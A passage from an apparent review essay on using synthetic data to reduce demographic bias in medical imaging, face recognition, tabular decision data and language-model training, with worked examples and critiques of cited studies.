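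*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026) compares synthetic with real training data. The largest difference in AUC between races was 0.013 or 0.014 for two networks trained on synthetic X-rays, compared with 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones. The evidence for age was weaker. Both networks trained on synthetic X-rays had a gap of 0.017, while the gaps for models trained on real ones ranged from 0.011 to 0.036, so at least one of those models did better.

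Small differences like these are hard to measure. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) points out that many studies of medical AI have too few real patients from minority groups to estimate accuracy reliably for each group. If a model catches 80% of cases among 50 patients with a disease, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 70% or 90%. A study this small cannot show whether a gap has fallen from 6 points to 3.

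The results of the X-ray studies mostly agree, which makes it plausible that synthetic images can narrow diagnostic gaps. However, the researchers who built or proposed each method also tested it. A stronger test would have an outside team compare several generators with oversampling on a large, diverse set of real patients.

### Recognising faces

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made unequal accuracy in face analysis widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs and found that the programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Common face datasets also included few such women, so more balanced datasets seemed an obvious remedy.

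Face recognition, unlike gender classification, involves determining whether two photographs show the same person. A network converts each photograph into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the system reports a match if the cosine of the angle between two vectors exceeds a threshold. A false match is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false non-match is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. To train the network, developers need many people and many photographs of each.

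Even balancing real faces does not reliably equalise these errors. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same kind of network on a collection with four equally represented ethnic groups and on a larger, unbalanced one. They used one threshold for everybody and measured the inequality in false match rates (FMR) across D groups with a Gini coefficient:

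inequality = D/(D − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |FMRᵢ − FMRⱼ| / (2D² × average FMR)

The result is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if all the false matches fall on one group. The same formula works for false non-matches. The researchers tested the networks on two sets of real faces, RFW and BFW, each with equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups:

| Training faces | Test set | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in false non-matches | Genuine pairs accepted |
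|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | RFW | 0.637 | 0.135 | 74.1% |
| Unbalanced | RFW | 0.637 | 0.064 | 78.5% |
| Balanced | BFW | 0.440 | 0.198 | 76.6% |
| Unbalanced | BFW | 0.820 | 0.135 | 74.9% |

The balanced collection nearly halved the inequality in false matches on BFW but did not change it on RFW, and inequality in false non-matches was higher on both. The collections also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance. Linghu and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to the strict thresholds that operators use. At such a threshold, false matches come only from the few pairs of strangers that the network scores as most similar. Balancing can change the average similarity between strangers without changing these extreme cases. The researchers got more even results in most of their tests by changing the training penalty to push apart similar-looking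 people from the same group.

### Training on invented people

A synthetic face generator must also produce many pictures of each invented person, varying pose, lighting and age while keeping the person's identity the same. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, found pictures in earlier synthetic datasets that were labeled as the same person but differed even in apparent gender or race. Their own generator starts from a vector for each person, changes it slightly for each picture, and keeps only pictures that stay close to the original vector.

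By the usual measure, this worked. A model trained on 12 million of their synthetic images reached an average accuracy of 94.93% on five standard tests, just above the 94.79% from CASIA-WebFace, a real collection of about half a million images. Wu and colleagues then compared accuracy across eight groups defined by race and sex. The table gives the share of genuine pairs that each model accepted in its worst and best groups, for datasets of about half a million images:

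| Training faces | BA-test: worst and best group | Gap, in points | BFW: worst and best group | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 98.78%, 99.78% | 1.00 | 89.52%, 94.57% | 5.05 |
| VFace10K (Vec2Face+) | 82.22%, 94.89% | 12.67 | 64.95%, 77.51% | 12.56 |
| DCFace (an earlier synthetic set) | 93.11%, 98.33% | 5.22 | 63.37%, 84.53% | 21.16 |

The model trained on VFace10K performed worst on Asian women in both tests. On BFW, it missed 35% of their genuine pairs, compared with 8% for the model trained on real faces.

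Measuring the gap as a ratio gives a different ranking. On BFW, the real-trained model missed 1.9 times as many pairs in its worst group as in its best, compared with 1.6 times for the model trained on VFace10K. Despite this lower ratio, the model trained on synthetic data did far worse on Asian women than the real-trained model did. These results are also limited evidence about deliberate balancing, because Wu and colleagues drew their synthetic identities at random rather than in equal numbers from each group. They also used a loose threshold, which accepted one in ten pairs of different people.

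Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 synthetic face datasets and collected published accuracy figures on RFW. A selection follows, with the gap between the best and worst groups added:

| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real, 4 million images) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 1.9 |
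| VariFace (synthetic) | 93.6% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 4.1 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 7.9 |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 84.2% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 6.1 |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 80.7% | 84.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 8.8 |

Every model in the review did best on Caucasian faces. Models trained on real faces did worst on Asian faces, while most of those trained on synthetic faces did worst on African faces. Switching from real to synthetic training data can therefore change which group has the most errors.

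VariFace is the best evidence for synthetic faces. It first generates a demographically balanced set of people and then varies the pictures of each person. A model trained on these pictures was more accurate than one trained on CASIA-WebFace in all four groups, and the gap between groups was roughly half as large. But VariFace is not public, so other researchers cannot easily check what made it work, and a larger collection of real faces produced better results still. The accuracy figures may also be too high for every model in the table. Linghu and colleagues note that such comparisons usually fit a separate threshold for each ethnic group, while a real system normally applies one threshold to everybody.

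In *SynthFaces*, the latest attempt at balance, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the vectors of about 50,000 real faces, which another program had labelled by race, age and gender. They then had it produce equal numbers of new vectors for each label and used a second generator to turn these into images. On BFW, a recognition model trained on 500,000 of the images had an accuracy disparity of 0.043, compared with 0.087 for Vec2Face data and 0.068 for HyperFace, another synthetic dataset.

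The smaller disparity came with much lower accuracy. On five standard tests, the SynthFaces model averaged 76.4%, against 93.5% for Vec2Face and 88.4% for HyperFace. Guessing would give 50% in every group and a disparity of zero, so a weak model can look fair simply because it does badly for everyone. Karpukhin and colleagues also report a relative measure:

error ratio for a group = false non-match rate in the group / overall false non-match rate

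Averaged over the five tests, the highest ratio for any racial group was 1.10 for SynthFaces, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face. High overall error also limits this ratio. If a model misses 5% of genuine pairs overall, a group in which it misses 10% has a ratio of 2, but if it misses 80% overall, no group can have a ratio above 1.25, because it can't miss more than 100% of a group's pairs.

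The SynthFaces model also used a larger network than the Vec2Face one, and Karpukhin and colleagues included no model trained on real faces for comparison. The result is compatible with balance making face recognition fairer, but differences in the networks and in overall accuracy could also explain it.

Karpukhin and colleagues also found that having the same number of faces in each group did not guarantee that the groups were equally varied. Synthetic people with combinations of race and age that were rare in the real data tended to look too much alike, so the researchers removed the most similar ones.

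### Diversity-washing and consent

Whitney and Norman encountered a similar problem while using synthetic data to test face recognition. One of them had created datasets to check how commercial systems perform in realistic conditions, such as on blurred surveillance images. The real datasets lacked some types of faces, so the evaluation also used Synthesis AI's software, which renders images of people. A user can choose each characteristic, such as race, or have it set at random.

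With race set to random, the software returned mostly white men and women. It lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women, although the dataset had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance. Choosing at random from a catalogue reproduces the catalogue's imbalances, and the software did not warn the user about them.

Their other example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 rendered faces. Microsoft started from scans of 511 people and used software to vary features such as hair, expression and clothing. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups, including Black women, had even fewer. If the dataset kept the proportions of the scans, it would contain about 5,900 faces of Black men, all derived from the same 30 people. Whitney and Norman object that Microsoft published little about how it chose the variations,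 some of which may carry racial associations, and that nobody knows how well they match the variety among real people.

Whitney and Norman call the danger "diversity-washing", in which a developer appears to answer a valid criticism of a dataset's coverage but does so only superficially. The extra faces improve the count, and a buyer or regulator who sees the count may trust the system more. They worry that this could legitimize face recognition itself, including its use by police, while the errors remain. Their examples show how easily a dataset can mislead people about its diversity, but Whitney and Norman did not measure how much accuracy a recognition system loses as a result. Measuring that loss requires experiments such as those on RFW.

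Whitney and Norman's other concern is consent. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has forced companies, including Everalbum and the company behind the weight-loss app Kurbo, to delete models trained on personal data they collected deceptively. This gives people some power over what others build from their data. Synthetic data weakens that power because an investigator has to trace a generated face back through the generator to the photographs behind it, often without good company records. The commission can also act against unfair uses of a model, as it did against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, but by then the system may already have harmed people.

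Defenders of synthetic faces also appeal to consent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider synthetic datasets an ethical alternative to photographs scraped from the web, since the published pictures do not show real people. Yet they acknowledge that developers commonly train generators on scraped photographs, including those in CASIA-WebFace, whose creators took nearly half a million images from a film website without asking the people in them. Publishing only the generated faces protects those people from some kinds of exposure, but they still have not consented to the use of their photographs.

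Developers can obtain consent for every source image. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, Microsoft built DigiFace-1M, a recognition dataset of 110,000 invented people, from scans of 511 people who had consented. A model trained on it scored 66% on African faces and 73% on Caucasian ones, not far above guessing. The unrealistic look of the pictures probably explains much of the low accuracy, so the small number of scans may not be the main cause. Whitney and Norman suggest that communities could create synthetic data to represent themselves, which would give them control over both consent and how they appear. They offer this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

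### When added images help

Synthetic images have narrowed gaps more in diagnosis than in face recognition, probably because the tasks differ. A diagnostic model detects signs of disease, and an enlarged heart looks much the same on an X-ray whatever the patient's race. A generator can therefore learn most of what it needs to depict the condition in one group from X-rays of another. In the experiment by Ktena and colleagues, synthetic images alone raised the AUC for enlarged hearts by 21.1%.

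A recognition model has to tell members of the same group apart, so it needs to learn how their faces vary. A generator trained on few of those faces has little information about that variation, and producing more images does not add any. Borsukiewicz and colleagues report that faces rendered from Microsoft's 511 scans gave state-of-the-art results for locating features that nearly all faces share, such as the eyes and mouth, but worked badly for recognition.

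Skin disease may lie between the two. Its appearance depends partly on skin tone, so images of light skin don't fully show how the same disease looks on dark skin. Ktena and colleagues found that training on synthetic images alone could beat a baseline trained on real ones for X-rays and tissue slides, but that real images mattered more in dermatology. Combining real and synthetic images has also worked for faces. It produced the best entries in the first of two international competitions that Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe, though some teams in the second beat real datasets with synthetic images alone.

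A developer can check whether added synthetic images help by testing the model on real images of the smaller group, preferably from another hospital or collection, and comparing the result with that of oversampling. The smaller group's own error rate matters more than the gap between groups, which can shrink if accuracy falls for everyone else. By this standard, VariFace improves on CASIA-WebFace, with accuracy 5.3 points higher on African faces and 1.7 points higher on Caucasian ones.

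## Removing the link between group and outcome in tables

Extra records of women or Black patients help a model learn how outcomes vary within those groups. Some developers go further and replace the whole table with a synthetic one in which a person's group carries little or no information about the outcome.

### Cutting arrows in a causal graph

Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one column to another means that the first influences the second. The columns with arrows into a given column are its parents. If the graph is right, the probability of any row is a product with one factor per column:

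P(X) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

Suppose a lender's table records race, postcode, income and whether a loan officer approved the application. Race has arrows to the other three columns, and postcode and income each have an arrow to approval. The product is then

P(race) × P(postcode | race) × P(income | race) × P(approval | race, postcode, income)

DECAF is a GAN with a separate small generator for each column. Each generator takes only that column's parents and random noise as input. The generators fill in a row in the order of the arrows, with race first and approval last, and a discriminator compares finished rows with real ones. After training, the developer can cut an arrow without retraining. To cut the arrow from race to approval, the developer gives the approval generator a substitute for the row's race, such as a value drawn at random from the race column. The row keeps its original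 race value, which the postcode and income generators still use.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large. In A, 80% of people live in the north of the city and 60% have a high income. In B, 20% live in the north and 40% have a high income. Within each group, postcode and income are unrelated. An applicant's chance of approval was 0.2, plus 0.4 for a high income, 0.2 for a northern postcode and 0.1 for belonging to A. The lender approved 70% of A and 40% of B. Of this 0.30 gap, 0.10 came directly from race, 0.12 came through postcode (0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2)), and 0.08 came through income (0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4)).

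Van Breugel and colleagues offer three ways to cut, each based on a definition of fairness. "Fairness through unawareness" removes only the direct arrow from race to approval. "Demographic parity" removes every path from race to approval. "Conditional fairness" spares the paths that run through an attribute the developer judges legitimate, in this case income. With stand-ins drawn at random from the real columns, the synthetic tables would look like this:

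| Cut | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | What still affects approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | Race, postcode, income |
| Direct arrow only | 65% | 45% | 0.20 | Postcode, income |
| All paths except through income | 59% | 51% | 0.08 | Income |
| All paths | 55% | 55% | 0 | Chance alone |

Cutting every path from race to approval closes the gap between groups by making approval random. Because income is related to race, the developer has to cut the arrow from income to approval, which also removes the difference in approval between rich and poor members of the same group.

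Removing the arrow from race to postcode would make the table look fairer, but a model trained on it would still benefit members of A more often. Synthetic members of both groups would be equally likely to live in the north, yet the model would still learn that a northern postcode adds 0.2, and real members of A are more likely to live there. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore judge a table by the predictions a model trained on it makes for real people, and they remove the arrows that lead into the outcome.

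Deleting the race column works less well than cutting the arrow from race to the outcome, because without the column, postcode and income act as proxies for race. In this example, deleting it raises the apparent value of a northern postcode from 0.20 to about 0.26, and the gap is about 0.24 instead of 0.20.

The stand-in determines who gains and loses. When the developer cuts only the direct arrow and assigns stand-ins at random, half of applicants are treated as members of B, so approvals in A fall from 70% to 65%. Using A as the stand-in for everyone would keep A at 70% and raise B to 50%. The gap would be 20 percentage points in both cases. Van Breugel and colleagues prefer a fixed value when the developer knows which group suffered discrimination, because refusing people at random is unfair whatever their group.

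All of this depends on the graph, which the developer draws from knowledge of the subject or estimates with an algorithm. Van Breugel and colleagues tested how much errors matter by randomly removing, adding and reversing arrows in a graph for credit data. Missing arrows made the synthetic data less realistic, but the method still reduced bias. But they excluded new arrows that would have created another indirect path from ethnicity to approval, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when a developer overlooks a proxy. If the lender's graph lacked the arrow from race to postcode, nobody would see a reason to cut the arrow from postcode to approval, and 0.12 of the gap would remain.

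The method also can't target error-rate gaps, because these depend on the predictions of a model that somebody else will train later.

### What the cuts cost in accuracy

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether the cuts work outside DECAF by applying them to nine generators in 2,520 runs on the Adult and COMPAS data. Some generators were GANs like DECAF, and others used a small diffusion model for each column. A third family counts how often values occur together in pairs of columns, adds noise to the counts, and generates a table that matches the noisy counts. To make a cut in this family, the developer leaves out any pair of columns that would complete a forbidden path.

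Six of the nine generators offer differential privacy, which adds noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a released result. The amount of noise made little difference to the parity gaps that remained after the cuts.

For each synthetic table, Golob and colleagues trained a model and tested it on real people whose records the generator had not used. The table below gives the largest parity gap for any protected attribute, followed by the AUC:

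| Generators | Data | No cut | Legitimate paths spared | All paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal diffusion | Adult | 0.159, 0.805 | 0.039, 0.622 | 0.025, 0.493 |
| Causal GAN | Adult | 0.164, 0.770 | 0.036, 0.612 | 0.018, 0.535 |
| Noisy counts | Adult | 0.210, 0.794 | 0.125, 0.737 | 0.103, 0.640 |
| Causal diffusion | COMPAS | 0.218, 0.647 | 0.159, 0.601 | 0.137, 0.515 |
| Causal GAN | COMPAS | 0.254, 0.653 | 0.219, 0.620 | 0.160, 0.554 |
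| Noisy counts | COMPAS | 0.234, 0.662 | 0.178, 0.644 | 0.168, 0.626 |

Golob and colleagues highlight causal diffusion as producing the fairest tables. On Adult, cutting all paths reduced the gap to 0.025, but the AUC fell to 0.493, which is no better than random guessing, and guessing would have treated the groups just as equally. The researchers tried to exclude such results by counting only runs in which the model had an AUC above 0.6 before the cut, but that does not exclude models that the cut itself made useless. When legitimate paths were kept, the model still predicted better than guessing, though it lost 60% of that advantage.

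On COMPAS, cutting all paths with causal diffusion did poorly on both accuracy and fairness, with an AUC of 0.515, close to chance, and a gap of 0.137 between groups. A model fitted mostly to noise can still favour one group by accident.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines when a fairness measure remains useful after developers turn it into a constraint. In the Adult result, the parity gap stopped being a useful measure, because it fell almost to zero without anyone receiving a better-founded prediction.

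The loss in predictive performance also depends on the graph and on which attributes the developer protects. Van Breugel and colleagues protected only sex in the Adult dataset, and kept the paths through occupation, working hours, type of employer and education. A model trained on their synthetic data had an AUC of 0.769 and a gap of 0.039, compared with 0.807 and 0.180 for one trained on the real data. Cutting all paths lowered the AUC to 0.672 and the gap to 0.001.

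### Accuracy about an unequal world

AUC measures how closely a model's ranking of people matches the recorded outcomes. If employers paid men more than equally qualified women, a model that ignores sex will rank some people differently from the record, so part of the drop in AUC only reflects the model not reproducing that pay gap.

That part can be small. In the earlier example, half of group A and 30% of group B repay their loans. Suppose a lender ranked everyone perfectly within their own group and approved the same top share of each. It would make ranking errors only between the 200 members of A who repay and the 200 members of B who hold the same positions in their group but do not repay. Half of those 40,000 pairs would be in the wrong order, out of 960,000 pairs of a repayer and a non-repayer, so the AUC would be about 0.98. Equal approvals alone therefore would not push a good model's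 AUC down to 0.493; the cuts do so because they also discard information about differences between members of the same group.

Van Breugel and colleagues added a known bias to a small table of credit applications by changing some approvals for one ethnic group to refusals. They trained models on synthetic versions of the altered table, then tested them on the original decisions for that group. Cutting the direct arrow from ethnicity to approval made the synthetic data fairer and also raised the AUC from 0.713 to 0.877. Deleting the ethnicity column instead gave 0.827 with the best ordinary GAN.

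But the researchers had put the bias on a single arrow themselves, so they knew where it was. They also treated the original credit decisions as unbiased, which real decisions may not be. Outside such experiments, developers rarely have a set of unbiased outcomes to test against.

Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026), in *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, do without a causal graph. Their diffusion model takes the protected attribute as an input, and they draw its two values equally often when they generate data. Equal numbers in each group do not make outcomes equal, so this does not guarantee demographic parity, although they state that it does "by construction". The lender with 1,000 people in each group still had a gap of 0.20. In Nagesh and colleagues' derivation, the remaining gap is the difference between the average predictions for the two generated groups.

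Their results became more equal. Averaged over three datasets, the lower group's rate of favourable predictions was 70% of the higher group's, compared with 46% for models trained on real data. But the AUC was only 0.708, while TabSyn, a generator with no fairness goal, reached 0.860. Lost information probably explains much of the gain in equality. On Adult, an earlier method called FairTGAN did slightly better on the ratio and clearly better on AUC.

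### Correcting the downstream model instead

Developers can also correct for bias after generating the synthetic table. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared eight corrections on differentially private synthetic versions of four datasets. Some adjust the table before training, for example by reweighting. Others add a fairness constraint to the training or change the finished model's predictions.

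Changing the predictions usually worked best. One method switches decisions close to the threshold, and another changes some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise error rates between groups. On a score that weighted performance and fairness equally, the better of these two beat the best adjustment to the table in 73% of comparisons and the best training constraint in 79%. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that these methods do well because they work directly on the decisions instead of learning a correction from noisy data. But like separate cutoffs, they generally require the lender to use each person's group in its decisions.

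The results also depended on the fairness measure. Across about 21,000 comparisons, the corrections reduced the parity gap in 74% of cases and the gap in true-positive rates in 73%. They reduced the gap in overall accuracy between groups in only 40% of cases, and on average made it slightly larger.

Golob and colleagues added their cuts to the same benchmark, using one of the count-based generators. With relatively little privacy noise, the parity gaps were:

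| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reweighting the table | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Equalising error rates after training | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Cut, legitimate paths spared | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Cut, all paths | 0.006 | 0.148 |

No method was best on both datasets. Cutting all paths left the smallest gap on Adult, but on COMPAS it left a much larger gap than the correction for error rates. Reweighting halved the gap on COMPAS but widened it slightly on Adult. The comparison also shows little about how much accuracy each method loses, because every model was at most about one percentage point more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome.

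Another argument for editing the table, from Golob and colleagues, is that a statistical agency cannot make users of its published data apply a correction, and some will train models for accuracy alone. If the agency cuts the path in the generator, every user receives the edited table. That is a good reason for an agency to edit a table meant for training models, provided it chooses the right paths to cut.

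### Who decides which paths are legitimate

A causal graph can show that 0.08 of the lender's gap runs through income, but not whether the lender should be allowed to act on income. Van Breugel and colleagues give two examples they consider clear. Education can fairly influence a person's chance of getting a job through the experience on their résumé, but race should not influence a loan through postcode, because that repeats redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain areas. They write that defining fairness correctly requires human knowledge and "careful public debate".

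In many cases, it is harder to decide whether a path is legitimate. For COMPAS, Golob and colleagues followed an earlier study in treating the number of prior offences as legitimate in one set-up. But that number also reflects unequal policing, so part of the effect of race passes through it. Another set-up treated only the severity of the current charge as legitimate. For Adult, both research teams treated occupation and working hours as legitimate, although discrimination in hiring and unequal duties at home can affect both. Calling a path legitimate means accepting whatever produced the difference in that column. It also assumes that race can act as a single cause in a graph, which some scholars dispute.

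Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, connect such choices to theories of equal opportunity. Under formal equality of opportunity, the lender must ignore race but may use everything else, which is close to cutting only the direct arrow. Under substantive equality of opportunity, people are responsible for the results of their effort but not of their circumstances. A developer who follows this view would leave only the columns that reflect effort unchanged, but income, education and criminal records all reflect both.

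Whoever builds the generator often decides which relationships to remove. Rodriguez and Howe (2019), in *In Defense of Synthetic Data*, ask "who gets to decide which relationships in a dataset are problematic". They want subject experts and representatives of the people in the data to take part, and every user to know what the developer changed. That would make the decision easier to challenge, but people who disagree about whether prior offences should count would still need a way to settle it.

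### The world as it is or as it should be

These choices reflect a disagreement about what a table is for. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) distinguishes the qualities that matter for a decision, such as reliability, from the recorded features that stand in for them. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so any claim about how well the records match them is an assumption.

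One such assumption, the worldview "what you see is what you get", is that the records distort the underlying qualities by at most a small amount. A recorded gap between groups is therefore real, and a decision-maker may act on it. The opposing worldview, "we are all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter, so a recorded gap is evidence of faulty measurement.

Castelnovo and colleagues describe a third position, from Hertweck and colleagues. On this view, groups may differ in their present abilities, and the records may measure these correctly, but the groups would have been equal if society had given them the same chances. The earlier in people's lives someone assumes equality, the fewer present differences they will accept as grounds for unequal treatment. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* likewise draws on earlier work in which the fairness of a distribution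 depends partly on what caused the inequality.

These positions justify different edits. If the lender's records understate the incomes of people in B, for example because they leave out informal earnings, a corrected table describes the applicants more accurately. If the incomes are right but reflect worse schools and unfair hiring, an edited table describes people who might have existed in a fairer society. The real applicants still have less money to repay a loan. A lender that chooses this edit should therefore budget for more defaults and not call it a correction of errors.

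Someone who believes that A and B are equally reliable can still believe that some members of each group are more reliable than others. Cutting the arrow from income to approval erases those individual differences too, so it goes further than either worldview requires. A better edit would adjust B's incomes and keep the order of people within each group. The disparate impact remover, one of the methods Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested, gives the groups similar distributions for each feature. It did little to reduce the gaps, possibly because their data did not meet its assumptions.

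### Hiding a disparity from analysts

Rodriguez and Howe argue for editing the data even when a developer could correct the model. A fair model does not stop an analyst or project manager from exploring the table, noticing that white men earn more, and concluding that they have more earning potential. Editing the table prevents that mistake. Rodriguez and Howe also reject the assumption that raw data are clean and trustworthy, so they do not consider an edited table automatically further from the truth.

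However, the same edit can hide discrimination from analysts who are looking for it. In the loan example with all paths cut, the published table would show equal approval rates and no sign of redlining, although the real lender had approved 70% of A and 40% of B. *The Synthetic Mirror* warns about this masking. Nagesh and colleagues acknowledge the danger in their own method, writing that a model trained on such data "may appear fair while operating in a biased world".

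Routine quality checks may not reveal the edit. Golob and colleagues measured how far each synthetic table departed from the real one across pairs of columns, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cutting all but the legitimate paths changed this distance by 0.001 on average, and cutting every path changed it by 0.004. They count this as a strength because the rest of the table stays accurate. But the measure averages over all pairs of columns, so the few pairs that matter to someone investigating discrimination have little effect on it.

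Editing can also protect an organisation from scrutiny. A lender, for example, could remove the evidence of its own discrimination from data it releases. Rodriguez and Howe suggest that companies could use the same techniques to remove commercially sensitive patterns, by treating them "as a form of bias". They hope this will persuade companies to share data they would otherwise keep private.

The objection is strongest when a publisher hides the edit or when outsiders can see only the edited table. Labelling the table, as Rodriguez and Howe propose, would warn researchers not to use it to study discrimination, but would not give them other data to use. Many agencies publish synthetic data because they cannot release the originals. They could publish the size of the original gap alongside the table, with noise added if necessary to protect privacy. In the loan example, the agency would report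 that the gap was 0.30 before the edit, with 0.12 of it passing through postcode.

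## Rewriting text to reduce bias in language models

A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so it picks up links between groups and roles from patterns spread over millions of sentences. Developers can't cut these links by editing a group or outcome column, as they could in a table, so they rewrite the sentences. In the most common method, counterfactual data augmentation, they swap the words that name a group and train the model on both versions.

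### How swapping works

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write a list of paired words, such as he/she and father/mother.
2. Find the sentences in the training text that contain a listed word.
3. Copy each sentence and replace the listed words with their counterparts, adjusting the grammar. "Her" becomes "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I saw her".
4. Train the model on the originals and the copies.

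Suppose a file has 100 sentences like "The nurse said she would be late", 90 with "she" and 10 with "he". A model trained on them will give "she" a probability of about 90% after "The nurse said". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped brings the total to 100 sentences with each pronoun, and the probability falls to 50%. The new sentences are as plausible as the old ones, because nurses of either sex can be late.

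Other swaps produce nonsense or falsehoods, as when "The lady is pregnant" becomes "The man is pregnant". Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, found subtler cases in ordinary web text. One sentence reported that a Catholic school had fired a teacher who listed her female partner's name in her mother's obituary. Their software changed "Catholic" to "Hindu", which made a true report false.

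In a manual check of 100 sentences per attribute, plain word swapping made the right decision in 40% of cases for gender, 23% for age and 6% for religion. Pronouns appear in sentences on every subject, but writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it is relevant. Görge and colleagues then had a language model choose the replacement words and reject bad results, which raised the figures to 77%, 78% and 46%. This stricter method left most sentences about age and religion unchanged, so it reduced the imbalance between groups by only 6% to 7% for those attributes, compared with 63% for gender.

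A swap also leaves unlisted words unchanged, so "Julia said she would bring her husband" may become "Julia said he would bring his wife", which still has a woman's name. Some sentences contain nothing to swap. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which uses the grammar of African American English but has no word that names a race.

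### Early results

Swapping had an early success in pronoun resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote test sentences about people in various occupations. Three kinds of system scored an average of 21.1 points higher on F1 when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the occupation. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken links. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a widely used training corpus used male pronouns for 80% of entities. Zhao and colleagues added a gender-swapped copy of the corpus, removed names, and used word representations that other researchers had adjusted to carry less information about gender. Together these changes eliminated the gap on the test, with little loss of accuracy on standard tests.

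Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that two methods of debiasing word embeddings left gender associations detectable in the distances between supposedly neutral words. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Debiasing can make "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" while leaving it near other words stereotyped as female. The study did not examine swapped text, so it is not direct evidence against augmentation, but it is a reason to test a debiased model in some way other than the one its developers used to debias it.

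### Tests on larger models

Görge and colleagues took three trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on text in which they had swapped gender terms and deleted strongly stereotyped sentences. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on unaltered text from the same source, a control that many earlier studies lacked.

One task was to complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times for each of 20 occupations. The results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, are converted here from the researchers' imbalance score into shares of the gendered words in its completions:

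| Training | Female share, jobs stereotyped as female | Male share, jobs stereotyped as male |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71% | 79% |
| Unaltered text | 60% | 80% |
| Plain swaps | 85% | 36% |
| Checked swaps | 74% | 53% |

Checked swaps brought engineers close to gender balance. But they made nurses more female than fine-tuning on unaltered text did, because Görge and colleagues only replaced male terms with female ones. They discarded the original sentences to avoid doubling the size of the file. If 90 of 100 engineers are "he" and a developer swaps half of those, the result is 45 men and 55 women. If 10 of 100 nurses are "he", the same rule leaves 5 men and 95 women. Keeping both versions of every sentence would have avoided this.

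On standard bias tests, much of the apparent benefit came from fine-tuning itself. One test uses questions that the given information cannot settle and measures how far the answers lean towards stereotypes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.112 before fine-tuning, 0.077 after fine-tuning on checked swaps and 0.016 after fine-tuning on unaltered text. Without the unaltered text as a control, researchers would have credited the swaps with an improvement that ordinary text produced without the work of swapping and checking.

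Fine-tuning on swapped text can also make a model less fluent, since the altered sentences differ from natural writing. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the sentences whose meaning the smaller target model was least certain about, for example the least certain 30%. They report less gender bias than with plain swaps and no loss of fluency, but their largest target model had only about 1 billion parameters.

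In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied swapping to a later stage of training, in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Their reward model tended to score an identical answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Ordinary reward training made a 4-billion-parameter model more helpful but widened the differences in how it treated people by race and gender.

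To counter this, Demir and colleagues assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They marked the pairs in which the difference should affect the answer and trained only on pairs in which it should not. Their best method compares answers under a single prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman and x′ the same prompt about a man. The researchers take the model's answers to x′, swap the gender terms so that they refer to a woman, and score them under x alongside the answers she would have received. Training then tries to reduce

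½ (average score of answers to x − average score of swapped answers to x′)²

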